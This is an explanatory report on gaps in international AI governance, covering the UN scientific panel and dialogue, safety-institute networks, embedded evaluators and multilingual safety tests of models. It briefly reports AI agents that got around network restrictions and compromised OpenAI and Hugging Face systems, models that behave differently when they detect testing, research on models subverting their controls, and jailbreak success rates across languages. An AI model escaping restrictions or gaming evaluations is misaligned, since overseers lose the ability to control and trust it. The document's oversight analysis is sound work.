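# Gaps in global AI governance: monitoring risks across borders and sharing access to computing power, data and models

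## The international bodies that deal with AI and how gaps between them are identified

Global AI governance consists of the rules, institutions and habits of cooperation that governments, companies and other groups use to try to steer artificial intelligence across national borders. It grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Governments have since signed declarations on AI safety, agreed on a treaty and opened national testing institutes. In July 2026, they met in Geneva for the first United Nations forum on AI governance open to every member state.

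Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres, commonly graphics processing units (GPUs). A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and only a small number of companies can afford the compute to build one. AI capacity is broader and includes the infrastructure, data, skills and public institutions that a country needs to build, test, use and regulate AI. A country may have very little AI capacity even if all its citizens have a chatbot on their phones.

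An AI model released in one country can do harm in many others, and most governments have no way to anticipate that harm. Most also lack the computing power, data and trained people to make AI serve their own needs.

### The main bodies

No organisation is in charge of AI internationally. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, trace the older international work on AI back to 2016, when Japan asked the digital ministers of the G7, the group of seven rich democracies, to study "networked AI". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, developed that study into a set of principles in 2019, which the G20 then drew on for its own declaration. The UN's two bodies dedicated to AI came later. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describe their first session and first report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.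 The table draws mainly on these two accounts.

| Body | Members | Powers | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) | 40 experts from all five UN regions, serving as individuals | None over states or companies | Annual report and thematic briefs, without policy recommendations |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) | Open to all 193 UN member states | None to bind anyone | Two-day meeting in 2026, another due in May 2027; Co-Chairs' Summary |
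| OECD, with the Global Partnership on AI | 44 governments | Non-binding recommendations | AI principles; scheme for company reports on the G7 code; work on incident reporting |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | The G7, with 49 more governments in a Friends Group | Voluntary code of conduct | Principles and code for developers of advanced models (2023) |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; its AI treaty is open to others | Treaty obligations for states that ratify | Framework Convention on AI (2024) |
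| AI summits | Governments and companies that the host invites | None; declarations are political | Declarations (28 countries joined the one at Bletchley in 2023); an international report on AI safety |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Government testing bodies from a small group including the UK, US, Canada, Singapore and the EU | None of its own; members act under national mandates | Shared work on testing methods and risk assessment |
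| International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency | Governments worldwide, plus companies | Voluntary technical standards | AI standards; yearly AI for Good summit |

The column on powers has the least in it. Only the Council of Europe's treaty creates legal obligations about AI, and these bind only the states that choose to join. The set of international bodies is also still changing, and the changes follow rivalries between states. Tanner and colleagues count 29 countries that signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which will probably be based in Shanghai. They also count 24 signatories to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips and minerals.

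### Finding a gap by listing functions

Whether a table like this has holes in it depends on what one thinks ought to be there. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), whose members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They put off the question of which existing agency AI governance should copy and asked first what jobs somebody would have to do. Their interim report of December 2023, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*, contains seven such functions:

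1. Assess regularly where AI is heading and what that implies.
2. Make governance efforts around the world interoperable and ground them in international norms, through a framework that the UN endorses.
3. Develop and harmonise standards, safety and risk management frameworks.
4. Facilitate the development and use of AI for economic and social benefit, through cooperation among states, companies and others.
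5. Promote collaboration on talent, access to compute, diverse datasets, responsible sharing of open-source models and AI-enabled public goods.
6. "Monitor risks, report incidents, coordinate emergency response."
7. Secure compliance and accountability on the basis of norms.

One can find gaps by asking who performs each function, for whom, and with what power. Scientific assessment is fairly well covered because the Panel performs it for all governments, though it cannot compel companies to hand over information. Model testing is harder to judge. According to Tanner and colleagues, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with five leading American developers to evaluate models before release, but a ministry in Nairobi or Bridgetown is not party to them. An inventory that recorded only whether testing takes place would miss this gap.

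The gap is larger for sharing compute, data and models than for monitoring, because none of the bodies in the table exists to provide these resources. On monitoring, the OECD works on systems for reporting AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes harm, and the safety institutes study risks. However, no body in the table is responsible for coordinating a response when one system causes problems in several countries at once.

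The Advisory Body also split the seven functions into fifteen smaller ones and estimated how long each would take to institutionalise. It estimated 6 to 12 months for scientific assessment, and 12 to 24 months for access to AI's benefits, capacity-building and joint research. Enforcement, emergency response and verification would take more than 36 months, which means after December 2026. These were rough guesses, and a missed date proves little. The Panel's members, for example, took up their posts only in February 2026, well after the period estimated for scientific assessment. But the estimates show that the Advisory Body expected sharing to be easier to organise than policing. It may also have been uneasy about its own wording on monitoring, since a diagram in the same document labels that function "reporting and peer review", which is much milder than coordinating an emergency response.

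A list of functions does not show what kind of institution would perform them well. In response to the interim report, two civil society organisations, Global Partners Digital and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (GPD and ECNL, 2024), objected that the Advisory Body had cited bodies for nuclear weapons, finance and other fields as examples without evaluating how effective they had been or how they would serve human rights.

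Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, come at the problem from the side of institutional design. They reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models:

- scientific consensus-building, as in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change;
- political consensus-building and norm-setting, as in the OECD or the G7;
- coordination of policy and regulation, as in the International Civil Aviation Organization;
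- enforcement of standards or restrictions, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities;
- stabilisation and emergency response;
- international joint research;
- distribution of benefits or access.

Almost all the bodies that governments have built for AI are meant to build consensus or coordinate policy. Enforcement bodies are especially common among scholars' proposals, and many of these are some version of an "IAEA for AI". Maas and Villalobos also argue that a gap does not always justify a new organisation. States can instead regulate at home and let the effects spread abroad, apply existing international law to AI, or adapt an existing agency, and recent practice has often favoured the last two.

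### The Advisory Body's final report

By September 2024, the UN AI Advisory Body had changed how it classified the gaps. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), describes gaps of representation, coordination and implementation. Representation gaps exist where whole regions have no part in an initiative that affects them. Coordination gaps arise between initiatives, which may develop into incompatible regimes, and within the UN. In the UN, the Advisory Body found 27 field-specific instruments that might apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and 29 other documents written specifically about AI, none of them binding. Implementation gaps arise where commitments do not produce results. Examples include weak follow-up, the shortage of infrastructure and talent, and the lack of a dedicated fund for AI capacity.

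Kerry and colleagues dispute that overlap between initiatives is much of a defect. They compare AI governance to the internet, where traffic can take another route when one fails, and they consider attempts to consolidate it premature. They argue that a central body would be slower and more exposed to quarrels between the United States and China. This is a good answer to complaints about duplication, but it is less persuasive where a function is missing altogether, because initiatives can't back each other up on work that none of them does.

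The Advisory Body's two lists do not match neatly. A country gains representation when it gets a seat, and two initiatives coordinate better when their secretariats talk to each other, but neither change gives regulators incident reports or universities GPUs. Monitoring and access fit under implementation, if anywhere, and the final report offers far more on access than on monitoring.

The Advisory Body recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network for capacity development, a global fund, a framework for training data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. None of these seven would inspect, verify or manage an emergency. On incidents, it suggested only that states voluntarily use the policy dialogue to share significant cases that had stretched or exceeded their agencies' capacity to respond. It concluded from its consultations that nobody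 had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, that such powers would first need treaty obligations behind them, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation.

It still left open whether a stronger institution is needed. The prospect of AI systems that nobody can contain might justify one, as might the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a responsible person, company or state. The members added that waiting for such a threat to emerge could mean responding too late, a concern that counts against their own position.

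States then created the Panel and the Dialogue but took up the other recommendations less fully. Kerry and colleagues report that when the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, it declined to back a UN-managed fund for AI capacity. They add that the Compact also left out the proposed new UN body to coordinate standards. The capacity network had reached the nomination stage by July 2026, with centres put forward by more than 20 states, according to Guterres in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*.

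### Counting the absent countries

The figure diplomats quote most often in this debate is 118, the number of countries that the Advisory Body's final report found were party to none of seven AI initiatives from outside the UN. The Advisory Body chose initiatives that cross regional lines: the OECD principles and the G20 principles, both from 2019, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's convention, a 2022 declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. It then counted how many of the seven each of the UN's 193 members was party to, based on which texts the country had endorsed. Belonging to the European Union or the African Union did not count by itself.

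Seven countries were party to all the initiatives: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 68 were party to at least one, and 118 were party to none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in the Latin American and Caribbean group, but no states in the Western group.

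The pattern is stark, but the exact figure depends heavily on which initiatives were counted. The G7, the G20 and the OECD restrict their membership, so most countries could not have been in them. The Advisory Body also excluded UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. Including any of these would have brought the number of countries left out close to zero. The count stops in 2024, but iAfrica reported that Morocco's ambassador to the UN, Omar Hilale, was still using it as a current figure in June 2026. It also measures endorsement, and endorsing the Bletchley Declaration did not by itself give a government test results or computing power.

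In November 2026, Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, according to a UN News story, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026), on allAfrica. The story does not explain how the countries were counted. The statement is hard to accept literally, because the General Assembly had unanimously adopted one of its AI resolutions in March 2024. He probably meant narrower discussions, perhaps the summits and clubs that the Advisory Body had counted. The figure supports the general picture of exclusion but adds little precision.

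### What the Dialogue was for and what it produced

The General Assembly established the Dialogue by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes the mandate, which is limited to discussing international cooperation, exchanging good practice and holding "open, transparent and inclusive discussions" on how to govern AI, with the aim of supporting sustainable development and narrowing digital divides. GDN Online reported from Geneva that the organisers did not intend the meeting to produce a treaty. The resolution sets venues for 2026 and 2027 only, and Tanner and colleagues describe a forum whose participants understood the Dialogue to have a mandate for just one more session.

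The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance did well as a remedy for poor representation. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives the Summary's attendance figures: more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government. The consultations beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in these submissions, while most other groups ranked safety first.

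The Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, then had to describe what the participants had in common. The UN's digital technology office sets out their four areas of "emerging convergence" in a library entry, UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that governments weigh opportunities against risks and build capacity as well as access.
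- Divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and narrowing them will take sustained investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- Governing AI takes cooperation among states, businesses and other bodies, and the UN is unusually well placed to bring them together.

Guterres had opened the meeting by asking for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying risks. None of the four areas is that specific. The passage on divides is more concrete because it names computing power and data, but it commits no government to supplying either. Maas and Villalobos note a familiar worry that very broad forums converge on the lowest common denominator, and the four areas seem to fit that pattern. A first meeting of two days could hardly have done much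 more. But on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres was still calling on states to begin discussions on a shared framework for managing AI risks, including common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models.

International bodies cover discussion of AI well, and almost any government that wants to state a view now has somewhere to do it and a scientific report to cite. These bodies appear to do much less to monitor risks across borders or to share computing power, data and models. That judgement is based so far on their mandates and membership lists. It would be wrong if governments outside the network of safety institutes regularly received the institutes' test results, if news of a serious incident in one country reliably reached the authorities in another, or if researchers in poorer countries could already get useful amounts of time on shared chips.

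## Scientific assessment of AI risks for all governments

Monitoring begins with finding out what researchers already know. Studies of AI risk are scattered across company reports, academic papers and test results, and many are out of date within months. Few ministries employ anyone who can judge them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote in its July *Preliminary Report* that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. An assessment body does this work for them by gathering the evidence, judging its strength and publishing the result in a form non-specialists can use.

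Two international efforts assess AI risks for governments. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, whose second full edition, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, appeared in February 2026. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

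### How the two bodies work

| Step | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the authors | Bengio leads a team of independent writers; about 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominate advisers who comment on drafts | The Secretary-General proposes 40 people from an open call; the General Assembly appoints them for three years |
| Subject | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage the risks | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI |
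| Evidence | Published research and whatever companies volunteer | Existing research; informal consultation with outside experts |
| Disagreement | The text notes where experts differ; the writers settle the wording | Broad consensus; no member has to endorse every point |
| Timing | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates between them | Annual report, with thematic briefs when the Panel sees a need |
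| Duty to respond | None | None; the Panel presents its report at the Dialogue |

The Panel has the better claim to speak to every government. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and no nationality may have more than two members. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but some work in industry. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. It would be hard to find 40 people who understand frontier models without including some who work on them. An Oxford submission to the negotiations, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), had proposed allowing at most three experts with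 industry ties in each working group.

The Panel may form working groups, consult outsiders and update the General Assembly up to twice a year, but like the Safety Report, it has no power to demand evidence such as a company's test results or logs.

How the Panel handles disagreement is less clear. At the launch, according to the United Nations transcript, Ressa described the findings as the minimum on which all 40 members agreed, "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". But a disclaimer in the report allows members to reject individual points. The report lists seven subjects on which the Panel could not reach confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs and how much it helps people who want to build biological weapons. It does not indicate which of the findings it presents had unanimous support and which ones several members doubted.

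### What the Panel found about monitoring

The Panel found that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be difficult for AI models, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Once models score near the maximum on a test, it can no longer show which is more capable. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Developers know most about their own systems, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. Several leading companies now hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they set those thresholds themselves and no one outside the companies verifies them.

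The Panel also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to companies' own codes of ethics. It found them fragmented and concentrated at the corporate level, with little measurement of their real-world effects. Some have no measuring tool, and others measure only inputs.

The figure counts kinds of instrument, so it is a poor measure of how much regulation exists. A rule may also work well even if nobody has measured its results. But a government choosing among 40 options has almost no evidence about which to copy. The Panel plans a thematic brief on this question, which could be its most useful publication for countries writing their first AI laws.

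### The evidence dilemma

The Panel cites the Safety Report for its central argument. Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but AI develops faster than researchers can study its effects, and some harm may be impossible to undo. Governments may therefore act too late if they wait for firm evidence, or choose ineffective or harmful measures if they act now.

Late evidence matters more for some decisions than for others. Evidence on employment lags because, as Bengio told reporters, studies take one or two years. The Panel cites a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but also Danish data that show almost no effect. A government that waits for clearer evidence can still retrain workers or change its taxes later. Waiting is riskier with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download,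 run and alter, because nobody can recall them after release.

Slow research explains only part of the delay. Ressa said at the launch that the gaps in evidence are mostly about access and standards, and events that summer support her. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel published an assessment on 21 September. Two months is fast for a scientific assessment, although the Panel still received the evidence only after the break-in. It was able to publish the assessment because both companies had disclosed what happened and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had investigated.

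The dilemma also doesn't settle whether governments should act early or wait. Opponents of regulation can cite it as readily as supporters, because acting on weak evidence is one of the risks it describes. It is least of an obstacle to measures that are cheap, easy to reverse and produce evidence of their own, such as incident reporting and independent testing. Governments can justify funding these without proof that a catastrophe is coming. Bengio suggested looking for decisions that hold up whether AI progress stalls or accelerates. The Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", which seems right for measures like reporting and testing. The dilemma is much harder to escape when a government is deciding whether to restrict the most capable models, because a mistake in either direction could have very serious consequences.

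### What the Panel cannot do

The UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has a mandate to issue assessments "synthesizing and analyzing existing research" (quoted in Danish, 2026, *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*). These assessments have the same gaps as the research they draw on. Most studies of AI's economic effects cover rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, and the Panel warns that policy based on them may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. The assessments are therefore least suited to the governments with the least expertise of their own.

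Danish, who works at the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked the Panel to estimate how much value AI companies extract from developing countries' data and to review existing arrangements for sharing AI's benefits. The July report contains no such estimate, and it lists the global AI supply chain, including data collection, as needing more investigation.

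At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not called for an international body to examine models before their release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work, and Ressa said that leaving them out made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. Many readers will still take two of the report's statements as recommendations. It describes a move from moderating content to regulating how systems are designed as the most urgent governance shift, and a UN platform for dialogue with developers as "one promising option".

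Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the Panel's neutral tone is political. He traces its definition of AI back through the EU's AI Act to the OECD and argues that each revision made the people who build these systems less visible. Policies that borrow the definition could then obscure who is accountable. He has a point about the definition, but elsewhere the report states plainly that private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025 and make many of the choices about training data, safeguards and release.

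Military AI is outside the Panel's mandate. The Panel reads this exclusion broadly and leaves out chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military. Military and civilian uses are hard to separate in general-purpose systems. The July report describes models that find unknown flaws in widely used software, an ability as valuable to an army as to a criminal or a security team.

### The thematic briefs

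Briefs let the Panel respond to events between its annual reports, though Oweke notes that they go through less scientific scrutiny. The Panel released its brief on the OpenAI incident as an advance unedited version. In the Panel's accompanying statement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio identified three conditions that researchers had long feared would occur together: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. The Panel's page for the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, adds that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern.

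The second brief, from November 2026, covers AI capacity. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the brief's main finding is that countries can use existing systems, run or adapt openly available models, or build their own. A country can adapt an open language model at modest cost using rented compute and carefully chosen local data. The Panel considers data the most reusable investment and the least funded. The UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, adds that counts of chips, models and trainees leave out much of what a country needs, including the ability to evaluate systems in its own languages.

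This is practical advice for a government with a small budget. According to Xinhua, the Panel suggests that countries taking the cheaper routes can avoid many AI risks. That may be true of risks from their own use of AI, but a country that runs only small, specialised models is still exposed to cyberattacks that others carry out with frontier models.

### The comparison with the climate panel

Commentators often compare the Panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. Both bodies synthesise existing research, avoid prescribing policy and give every government the same text. Shared facts leave negotiators with less to dispute, but the Council of Europe agreed its AI treaty before the Panel existed. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) therefore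 goes too far in presenting technical consensus of this kind as a prerequisite for any global commitment.

The IPCC's timetable would be too slow for AI. Oweke puts its assessment cycle at six to seven years, which allows for extensive review. A six-year cycle ending in July 2026 would have begun in mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Even the Panel's report, with data up to May 2026, came too early to cover the OpenAI incident. Evidence about AI is also harder to get, since much of what matters about a frontier model is known only to the company that built it, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere with public instruments.

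However, the members wrote the July report in about a month and a half, and the haste led to an error in the executive summary. The main text states that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The summary gives the figure as "over 60% of jobs", uses 1945 as the baseline and does not mention the United States. A slower review would probably have caught the mistake, and the summary is the part that ministers are most likely to read.

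The larger difference is the role of governments. IPCC member states help to define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, whereas the Panel's members decide all of this themselves. During the negotiations, according to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have a loose guiding role, and richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for political influence. At the launch, Bengio defended the outcome by pointing to the political wrangling over IPCC summaries. His argument is reasonable, but the Panel gives up one benefit of government approval, which is that governments find it awkward to dismiss text they have already agreed to.

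The Panel also has no treaty to inform. IPCC reports feed into the Paris Agreement's regular review of collective progress, while the Panel's reports go to the Dialogue and to a 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. No government has to reply to the July assessment. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres told reporters that the assessment would go to every government and that what happened next was "up to all of us".

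IPCC reports use standard terms such as "high confidence" to show how firm each finding is. The Panel could easily adopt a similar scale in its first comprehensive report, due in 2027, without giving governments any control over the text.

### One assessment or two

The two assessments differ enough in scope to justify some overlap. The Safety Report can examine the technical risks of general-purpose AI in depth, while the Panel also covers schools, farming, children's rights and the needs of countries that will never train a frontier model. They also have different weaknesses. The Safety Report depends on the support of a few dozen governments and the Panel on a UN that is short of money, so either could continue if the other lost its backing.

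The Panel's defence against the charge of duplication is weak. It contrasts its continuing work with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives", but the Safety Report has already appeared in two full editions and several updates. The Panel and the Safety Report draw on the same small pool of experts, and a ministry with one AI official has to find time for both.

Agreement between the two is also weaker evidence than it seems. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and the Panel relies on the Safety Report for the evidence dilemma and for its claim that safety assurance largely depends on developers' goodwill, so a minister who reads the same warning in both documents has not received two independent opinions. The Panel would be more useful if it left most of the technical synthesis to the Safety Report and focused on subjects that the Safety Report barely covers, such as whether any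 of those 40 types of governance instrument work.

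## Testing AI models: which governments can do it and who receives the results

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Safety Report can only summarise tests that others have run. Outsiders can't thoroughly test most frontier models without the developer's help, because the models are kept on the developer's servers. Officials therefore depend on what developers choose to share, which the Panel calls an information asymmetry. Companies also largely design the safety evaluations of their own models. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which go through rigorous independent testing.

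### How a test result reaches a government without testers

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the finished model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. It also let METR read the model's raw reasoning and gave it answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR ran the tests itself, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post reporting the results.

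A government with no testing body receives only that post unless OpenAI briefs it separately. Its officials can't tell whether OpenAI's review changed anything, and they have no right to rerun a test or ask for a different one. The content may also be of little use to them. METR started with a suite of software tasks that it uses to estimate how long a task a model can complete. Those estimates are good evidence of how fast AI agents are improving, but they don't help a central bank that wants to know whether the model will write mobile-money scams in a local language.

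METR had deeper access earlier in the year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI opened their most capable internal models to its staff for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. This helps outside readers, who could not otherwise tell how much the redactions hid.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

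Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates models, argues that testers usually arrive too late. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it points out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose long before OpenAI had a finished model to test. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. It had an interest in recommending this because it was preparing to become such an evaluator, but a check shortly before release would indeed have missed the incident.

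Both companies have since given evaluators access. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access", and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see that material and report their reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

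OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering the research organisations METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the team may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

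OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) also concludes that the pilot falls short, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily.

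Governments outside the United States gain from this, mainly on risks that are the same everywhere. If METR found that a model was likely to escape its developer's control, the finding would matter as much in Accra as in Washington. However, Ghana's government would apparently learn of it only if it were published. Embedding lets evaluators work more closely with a company, but foreign governments still have to take the evaluators' conclusions on trust and can't set their questions. The work announced so far concentrates on misaligned models and company safeguards, and little of it would tell a country how a model behaves in its own languages.

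The terms could still change. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. Governments that want direct briefings on serious findings would do well to ask for them before the companies' own arrangements become the standard.

### The network of AI safety institutes

Alternatively, governments can test models themselves and share what they learn. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations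 driven forward*).

The new name describes the work fairly well, since members mostly develop testing methods together and don't issue joint verdicts on new models. In July 2026 they met in Seoul as they completed their first best-practice guide, which covers choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full abilities and making results comparable. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents the guide as help for outside evaluators. Countries outside the network can use it too, but it doesn't give them any test results. Members also have their own priorities. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the US institute, wrote in February that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

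Money is short by industry standards. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, put the institutes' average budget at $10 million, with staffs of a few dozen. If that is a yearly figure, the ten members have about $100 million between them. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation, which is about twice as much per year. The average also hides large differences in what members can do. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multiyear mandate but, on the public record, no dedicated compute, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

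Adan and colleagues also went through the published reports on the network's three joint testing exercises and recorded what each member did.

| Member | Exercises with a recorded role | Exercises it led or co-led | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
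| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| European Union | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the third exercise, on AI agents in July 2025, Kenya's staff wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore's institute ran those tasks on its own platform, and the scoring followed the institute's methods. Kenya got risks that matter in East Africa into an international test, but the published reports give no sign that it could repeat the test alone. Canada has no recorded model runs either, so poverty alone doesn't explain Kenya's limited role. Both countries may have chosen their roles, and the reports may leave out some of what they did. By October 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no later joint exercise.

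### Testing safety in ten languages

The second exercise, in February 2025, is the most useful for countries outside the network. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members took 699 English prompts and translated most of them into nine other languages, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Swahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, on these prompts. A third model rated every response, and human annotators checked the ratings and corrected those they disagreed with.

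On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15%, except on privacy, where they did worse in English than in several other languages. They did worst on jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts.

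The two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili, but the published results call them Model A and Model B without identifying them, so a ministry in Tanzania couldn't use the results to choose between them. The ministry could run the prompts itself, since the institutes published them and anyone can download both models, but it would only learn about two models from 2024. The original results also came from a single run per language with few annotators.

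The exercise also compared an automated judge with human reviewers, and they disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15.0% of Telugu ones. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of another person's hair, and the model gave practical advice with some warnings. The automated judge accepted the answer because of the warnings, but the human reviewer rejected it. In the exercise on agents, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41% depending on the judging model, and Adan and colleagues report that it was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Automated judging is attractive to poor countries because it is cheap, but it is least reliable in some of the languages they need.

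More recent evidence also shows weaker safeguards outside English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, on 75 harmful requests in six languages.

| Language | Unsafe responses out of 75 |
|---|---|
| English | 0 |
| Tagalog | 5 |
| Swahili | 8 |
| Bengali | 8 |
| Hindi and Yoruba | 14 together, out of 150 |

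Across the five languages other than English, the model gave 35 unsafe responses to 375 requests, or 9.3%. It gave none to the 75 requests in English, but the experiment is small, and the true English rate could be as high as about 4%. The experimenters also relied on machine translation and an automated judge, which may have misread some responses. The results are weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026. They are more relevant to governments with small budgets, which are more likely to run a small open-weight model than to pay for the best one.

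### Systems already in use

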